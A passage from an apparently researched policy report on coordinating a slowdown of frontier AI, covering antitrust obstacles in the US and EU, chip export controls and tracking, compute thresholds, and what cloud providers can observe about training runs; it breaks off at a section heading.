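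Lifland (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Gan's table doesn't independently support Lifland's view, because it uses risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Someone who thinks safety research will succeed within a year or two, as Amodei seems to, would also see much more value in a short delay.

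In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. But Chinese companies have a different reason to resist a slowdown, because a common limit on speed may keep a company that is behind from catching up. The United States also restricts China's access to the best chips. A Chinese developer could therefore see pacing as a way for American companies to protect their lead, even if Amodei and Altman are sincere.

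A longer lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful without China's agreement, but would make a freeze less attractive to China. As the gap shrinks, American companies can achieve less by slowing down alone, but China has less to lose from a shared limit, as the Soviet Union did by 1972.

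## Does competition law stop a few firms from agreeing to slow down?

If the leading American companies agreed on a shared limit, they might be breaking the law. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop rivals from jointly producing less than they would separately, and a promise to train fewer or weaker models looks much like that. Such agreements harm customers most when there are few companies. American law forbids three bakers out of a hundred from agreeing to bake less, even though their customers can still buy from the other 97. If every frontier developer agreed to slow down, customers who wanted a better model would have no other supplier.

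### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could be illegal *per se* because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

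An agreement to pause might also be illegal under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous for the public.

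AI companies would make a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so this is mainly a difference of scale. A better distinction may be that the engineers restricted bidding in the hope of indirectly improving safety, while a pause would directly restrict the dangerous activity. Still, no company can be sure a judge would accept either distinction.

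Wrongly judging an agreement to be legal could be expensive, since private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown made a monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of 50 million subscribers. They would lose $600 million in a year, the damages would be $1.8 billion, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it. State attorneys general can sue too, even if the federal government chooses not to. Felstead argues that these risks deter companies even from cooperation that would probably survive in court.

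Courts also will not enforce an illegal agreement. Companies would normally deter cheating with a contract that sets penalties, but if the pause is illegal, a company that kept to it could not sue a rival that broke it.

### Ways to get permission

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities would owe only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lost a lawsuit. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to temporary limits that are open to review and demonstrably reduce a specific risk.

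The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, used to have guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered joint research, but only if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. An AI safety agreement works best when it includes every developer near the frontier, which would leave few or no independent efforts to compete with it.

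The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which gives the department's current view on whether it would sue. This would suit a specific plan, such as a joint testing programme. However, a favourable letter would not stop customers or a state from suing, so it offers less protection than a statute.

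### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a shared cap on AI training almost exactly. An agreement escapes the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
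- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- it contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require
- it doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products

A pause would be hard to justify under the first condition, since its purpose is to slow technical progress, though companies could argue that avoiding a disaster is an economic benefit. The last condition is harder to meet when an agreement covers all the leading companies. They would have to show that they still competed in other ways, such as on price or on products built from existing models.

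Before 2004, companies could ask the European Commission for an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and defend that judgement if challenged. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that since 2004 the Commission has written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors. It covers environmental and other sustainability standards, and there is no equivalent for AI safety. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this does not exempt companies from the law. An American waiver would not exempt them in Europe either, where the same companies sell their models.

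### Three kinds of agreement

The rules treat safety agreements very differently depending on what the companies agree to do:

| Agreement | Probable position in the United States | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Lawful under the rule of reason | The companies also reveal prices, launch dates or product plans |
| Common testing standards | Lawful under the rule of reason | The standards shut out smaller rivals, or serve as a way to delay products together |
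| A shared cap on training or research | At serious risk of being illegal outright | The cap itself |

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is similarly hopeful about joint safety work and thinks existing law leaves developers more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences. Some AI safety research might already qualify for this exemption, though Felstead would prefer Congress to say so.

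Companies may still avoid useful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but concentrated on models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because the companies could find problems before customers had access, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

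The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. Felstead compares three versions. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because section 1 requires an agreement. If the developers sign a pact, the risk is high. In the middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but a failure at one company would still halt work at another, much as it would under a pact.

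METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the auditor version already exists. But METR has no power to halt either company's training, and giving it that power would create the legal problem.

Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers need clear commitments, prompt notice, inspections and penalties for cheating to trust each other. A plaintiff would use the documents that record these terms to prove that the developers had conspired.

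Rivals can legally slow down without an agreement if each watches the others and responds, as Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms do. But in the laboratory markets described earlier, larger groups seldom coordinated unless they could talk. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to talk, so it probably makes the number of developers matter more than it otherwise would.

Reducing the number of developers wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. OpenAI once promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it, but acting on that promise might be illegal. Felstead explains that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to agree to accept its help. The charter also refers to "case-by-case agreements".

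### The fight over a waiver

Anthropic had raised the legal problem before its chief executive called for pacing. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes the company asking regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. In mid-2026, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm that studies AI's effects on society, wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This conditional offer would become an agreement if the other developers accepted it.

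In September Amodei asked the government for help, writing that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part in talks between developers. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption before it started work, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

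The two chief executives may have been thinking of different steps. A company can let in outside evaluators without making any agreement with a rival, so Altman was probably right that this could start at once. A joint limit on speed does require an agreement, and even Amodei's narrow waiver might not cover it if the waiver protected only the companies' conversations and not any resulting agreement.

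Officials reacted badly. On 15 September Ferguson, speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his reason, which was that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a bigger request than Amodei's. The "moat" in the title is a business advantage that keeps rivals out.

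Some members of Congress were more receptive. Gold (2026) reported that week, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

In the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, but they also advise on how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Like Miller, they therefore see options besides an exemption or silence. Their suspicion is more persuasive against a broad exemption, which companies could use to protect their profits, than against a waiver limited to specific safety problems, particularly if officials could attend the talks and publish the results. A binding cap on training may require some change in the law anyway.

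On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

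The plaintiffs use the waiver request as evidence against the companies, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They present Amodei's question about the law as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

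The posts alone look like weak evidence. Musk's "Dario is right" commits nobody to anything, and courts don't treat similar behaviour by rivals as an agreement without further evidence. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but they would still need to show that the companies had discussed limiting speed, not only safety practices. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they had lost something, which is difficult when nobody outside the companies can tell whether progress slowed down. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation if a company's lawyers start advising its executives not to discuss pacing at all.

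Eleven days after the lawsuit, the White House accord committed six companies to regular meetings on safety standards. Such meetings are probably lawful if they stick to standards, but they become legally risky if the companies discuss when they will train or release models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that members of the administration's AI task force also met all six companies.

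Official approval doesn't make an agreement legal, though. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme. No statute authorises the accord either, so it would probably not protect a company that agreed to a cap at one of the meetings.

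Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, objected to the accord for a different reason. She calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

### When the state makes the rule

A statute could impose the same limit without the legal risk. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a certain level of danger, a company that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring with its rivals.

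The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). The case concerned a California programme that made raisin growers keep part of their crop off the market to support the price. Growers who arranged this privately would have been an ordinary cartel. But the court upheld the programme because the state had adopted and enforced it, even though growers had proposed it and voted for it.

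Companies may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei's November proposal for legislation is therefore legally safer than Altman and Brockman's suggestion that labs agree on limits among themselves, though a law could also adopt those limits.

Unlike a private pact, a statute can also bind companies that would never have agreed to it, including newcomers, and the government can punish those that break it. A waiver would make a voluntary pledge legal, but in Gan's model the pledge still wouldn't last.

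Ferguson's worry about newcomers also applies to statutes, because a large company can afford tests and paperwork that a small one cannot. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the limit only to the most capable models. But it would first have to agree on a limit, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that such a law was close.

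## How can control of chips constrain many developers at once?

A national law does not apply to developers in other countries, but nearly all developers train their models on chips from the same few suppliers. If those suppliers chose to sell only to developers that followed a rule, or if governments required them to, the rule could bind many developers, including some that do not trust each other. Chips are therefore the main test of the necessity claim, that developers can coordinate only if there are few of them.

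### One supplier instead of 190 understandings

If every developer needs an understanding with every other, *n* developers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 understandings, but *n* relationships are enough if they all depend on one supplier.

| Developers | Understandings between pairs | Relations with one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

A shared supplier doesn't reduce the number of agreements needed among two or three developers, but it greatly reduces the number needed among 20. This count exaggerates the supplier's advantage, because 20 developers could sign a single treaty. Each would still have to worry about the other 19, though. In the many-player stag hunt described earlier, where each rival has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all 19 are careful is about 14 per cent. If a developer is instead 90 per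 cent sure that the supplier will stop anyone from cheating, the chance that all its rivals are careful is at least 90 per cent, however many there are.

The supplier can do this because it knows how many chips each customer has bought and can refuse to sell more. A refusal takes effect quickly because the industry is growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A developer that can't buy new chips keeps its old ones, but at that rate its share of the world's capacity falls by about 70 per cent in a year.

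Even if this is obedience rather than coordination, the developers would still be following a shared rule that each is tempted to break, and each could accept it more easily because its rivals were bound too. So the claim that a small number is necessary is wrong about developers, but it is still true of the supply chain as a whole, where the number has to be small at some point. If 20 companies could make advanced chips, a developer that one of them refused would go to another. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from having few producers of CFCs.

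### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

The fullest version of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other things that go into an AI model, and with the finished model, on four properties:

| | Easy to detect | Easy to deny to others | Easy to measure | Concentrated supply |
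|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | High | High | High | High |
| **Data** | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Algorithms** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Talent** | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Trained model** | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But only one user at a time can use a given chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Chips also have published speeds, so an inspector who counts them can calculate their total computing power.

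Large data centres are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite pictures to study a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They estimated the site's power from the number and size of the cooling units outside each building. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours around moving fans suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the total at 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which first shipped in 2022.

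That estimate is impressive for outsiders, but its plausible range was 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite pictures also can't show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers. Sastry and colleagues add that a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

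### Four steps in the supply chain

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Chipmakers, above all Taiwan's TSMC, use these machines to manufacture chips that other companies design. Each leading AI chip also has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to its processor, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle.

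| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only one | No home-made machines likely until after 2030 |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT is about two generations behind |
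| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States), which will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Huawei will produce about 0.9 million |

The 2020 figure comes from Sastry and colleagues, and the 2026 estimates and most of the judgements about China come from Epoch AI. Design is the least concentrated of the four steps. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90 per cent, but Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own use. TSMC makes the advanced chips for all three companies, so the lower concentration in design matters less.

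### Export licences

Governments most often control chips through export licences. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad must first ask its government, which can refuse or set conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology or tools, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses.

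Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the United States has been tightening controls on advanced chips for China since October 2022, with some reversals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

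The repeal was part of a new rule that took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- Exporters need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

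The second part covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of the computing power at Horinger. Data centres already above this limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

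The United States still lets Nvidia sell some chips to China directly. Officials approve sales of the H200, which is one generation behind the Blackwell chips, case by case. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, which China could previously buy only in limited quantities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times Huawei's output for the year, and a single U.S. decision can therefore affect China's supply more than all of Huawei's production does.

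Congress may soon narrow that discretion. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to be included (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the bills had become law by 5 December.

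These rules show that a supplier country can restrict dozens of Chinese developers without negotiating with any of them, but they are not yet a common rule. Under the November rule, whether a company needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters, not on how carefully it trains its models. The rule also does not limit what American developers do with their chips. A safety agreement would need licences that depend on conduct and apply to developers everywhere.

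### Registries and location checks

A licence covers a reported sale or transfer but doesn't track the chip afterwards. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which each chip would have an identity number and its owner would report selling, moving or destroying it. Inspectors could then compare the registry with the chips in a data centre. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. That number is manageable, since US states already keep records of more than twice as many new cars and light trucks sold each year.

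A registry depends on honest reports, so a government would also want to check where chips are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, because even light couldn't travel further and back in that time. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the main danger is that someone copies the secret key to a device nearer the server.

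The Chip Security Act, also in the defence package, would require a way to check whether exported chips had been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, company statements and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

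In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" inspections, which give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspector arrives. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. The bill would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which is a long time given that Anthropic's top models improved noticeably within three weeks this autumn.

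### Limits measured in operations

Licences, registries and location checks help regulators control who has chips. Regulators could also limit what developers build by setting a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. They can estimate this total from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer uses them and how long the run lasts. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days.

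Several laws already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that passes either threshold can keep training but takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans.

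A cap would need a means of enforcement. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that could connect to only a limited number of others, which would make them useful for running models but poor at training large ones. They also discuss locks that would stop a large training run unless several parties approved it. A rival country could hold one of the keys to such a lock, so neither side would have to trust the other's promise to stop. Both ideas need more research, and a badly designed lock could give someone dangerous power over the world's computers.

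### Five governments instead of 20 developers

Control of chips shifts the coordination problem from developers to the suppliers' governments, which have to agree with each other. The most important are those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. There are 10 possible pairs among five governments, compared with 190 among 20 developers.

The five governments may not all need to agree, because the steps in a supply chain depend on one another. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without EUV machines, so the Netherlands can stop a country from making those chips even if the other four governments would help. But memory has several suppliers, so if South Korea refused to sell it and the United States allowed sales, the buyer could turn to Micron. A control is therefore strongest where one country has a monopoly, and governments have to coordinate wherever two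 or more countries sell substitutes.

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping an EUV chip-making machine to China, and that was enough to keep the technology out. When the United States restricted a wider range of chip-making tools in October 2022, its own companies lost sales, but China could still buy some substitutes from Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon, or older lithography machines from ASML. The United States therefore needed Japan and the Netherlands to join the restrictions.

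The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish it. Each then acted under its own law. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July, and in September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. China announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, days after the Dutch published their rules. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment can themselves depend on materials that other countries control.

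The understanding has held for the most important tools, ASML's EUV machines, which China still does not have. It has been less effective for older tools. Chinese companies bought many of them before and after the rules took effect, and China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. SMIC can use deep ultraviolet machines to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, though this is slower and more expensive. The United States has repeatedly asked its partners to tighten their controls, and in 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing requirements to two older ASML models.

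The third measure in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would press allies to bring their controls on tools closer to America's. The proposal suggests that the 2023 understanding did not settle the matter. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections to all three measures.

Taiwan and South Korea have had less influence. Since December 2024 the United States has applied its own controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory that Korean companies make with American technology. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in 2025. American power makes coordination easier than it would be among five equally powerful governments, much as Olson expected a dominant member to act for a group. It also makes the arrangement depend on one government, which relaxed its rules on the H200 chip and could relax others.

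### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Controls can fail if restricted chips reach China anyway or if China makes its own. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That is nearly nine times the power used by the AI chips at Horinger, and Nvidia's recent chips do more work per watt than Huawei's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a congressional inquiry into whether officials mishandled one investigation of diverted chips in Singapore.

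Suppliers also have a reason to overlook violations, because they earn money from every chip they sell. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. For a chokepoint to work, a government must be willing to check on the supplier as well as its customers.

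Even with smuggling on this scale, the controls hinder Chinese developers, who pay more for smuggled chips, wait longer for them and can't openly ask Nvidia for help. Enforcing a safety agreement, however, would require much tighter controls. A leak of a few per cent matters little if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but it could be enough for a secret training run.

Chinese chips are a small source of supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power will be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's. Memory is the main bottleneck. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the computing power it produces could stay at about 1 per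 cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only 11 per cent.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

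Some evidence points the other way. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that Z.ai, which is on an American blacklist, has built a huge data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the site were full and had Horinger's ratio of chips to power, it would hold nearly half a million H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. That seems unlikely, so much of the site is probably empty. But Z.ai's models are within a year of the frontier, even though the blacklist makes it hard for Z.ai to buy American technology.

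The US lead over China in chips has generally produced a surprisingly small lead in models. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. Legal sales of H200s, smuggling, rented chips and distillation help to explain this. So a chip control that leaves these routes open slows developers without stopping them.

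Controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually remove the chokepoint. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't meet demand in China and has put off selling AI chips abroad, so developers in other countries can't yet turn to Huawei if American suppliers refuse them.

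### Models that need fewer chips

The most serious limit is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would soon need far fewer:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
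|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

After two years, the number of chips is close to the 760 that the November rule allows a Chinese company to rent without a licence. After three, the chips would fit in a few rows of an ordinary data centre, where no satellite could identify them. Barnett and Scher similarly acknowledge that rival countries can see each other's projects today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

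Thresholds in current laws are already becoming less effective. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not count as frontier models under California's definition, although Anthropic would still have duties under the law if any of its models passed the threshold. On the assumptions above, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, or somewhat longer given Huawei's weaker software. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the improvement in models now comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. An operations threshold is therefore a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be.

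Better algorithms also help the leading developers. A developer with 25 times as many chips as another can use the same discoveries to build something better, so control of chips still affects who reaches a new level of ability first. But a government that wants to keep every developer below a fixed level of danger would have to cut its threshold to a sixth each year and look for ever smaller data centres.

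Chip controls may also slow improvements in algorithms. Researchers find better methods by running many experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on only the largest training runs would free chips for those experiments, so developers might learn sooner how to train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap. A cap on the total computing power each developer uses for research would avoid this, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, and both often run on the same chips.

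## What can cloud providers do, and what escapes them?

An export licence affects a chip only when somebody sells or moves it. A cloud provider, which rents out the computers in its data centres, keeps control of its chips and can cut off a customer within minutes. Cloud providers are therefore another possible chokepoint, and one that governments can use more precisely than export licences.

A developer without its own data centre can rent a number of chips from a cloud provider for a set time. It can pay by the second or the hour, or reserve chips for months, as it would for a large training run. The chips usually have to be in one place with fast connections between them. The developer logs in over the internet and loads its own software and data, while the provider supplies power, cooling and repairs.

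### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews with providers and their privacy policies to work out what providers know about their customers:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, location of logins | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
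| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the work slows down |
| Code, training data and model | No | Not applicable |

A provider knows how much computing a customer buys but not what it is for, though it can sometimes guess from the pattern of use. In 2024, a frontier training run kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. When a customer serves a model to the public, chip use rises and falls with demand, and answers constantly go out over the internet.

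Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test on more than 3,000 jobs, it told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. That may not be accurate enough. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were frontier training runs, and classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would catch nine or ten of the training runs but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, so real jobs would be more varied, and that some customers would try to hide what they were doing.

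Some newer chips can run a job in a sealed area that the provider can't look into and produce a signed statement about the job. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing its model, that it ran a certain safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

### Four jobs for providers

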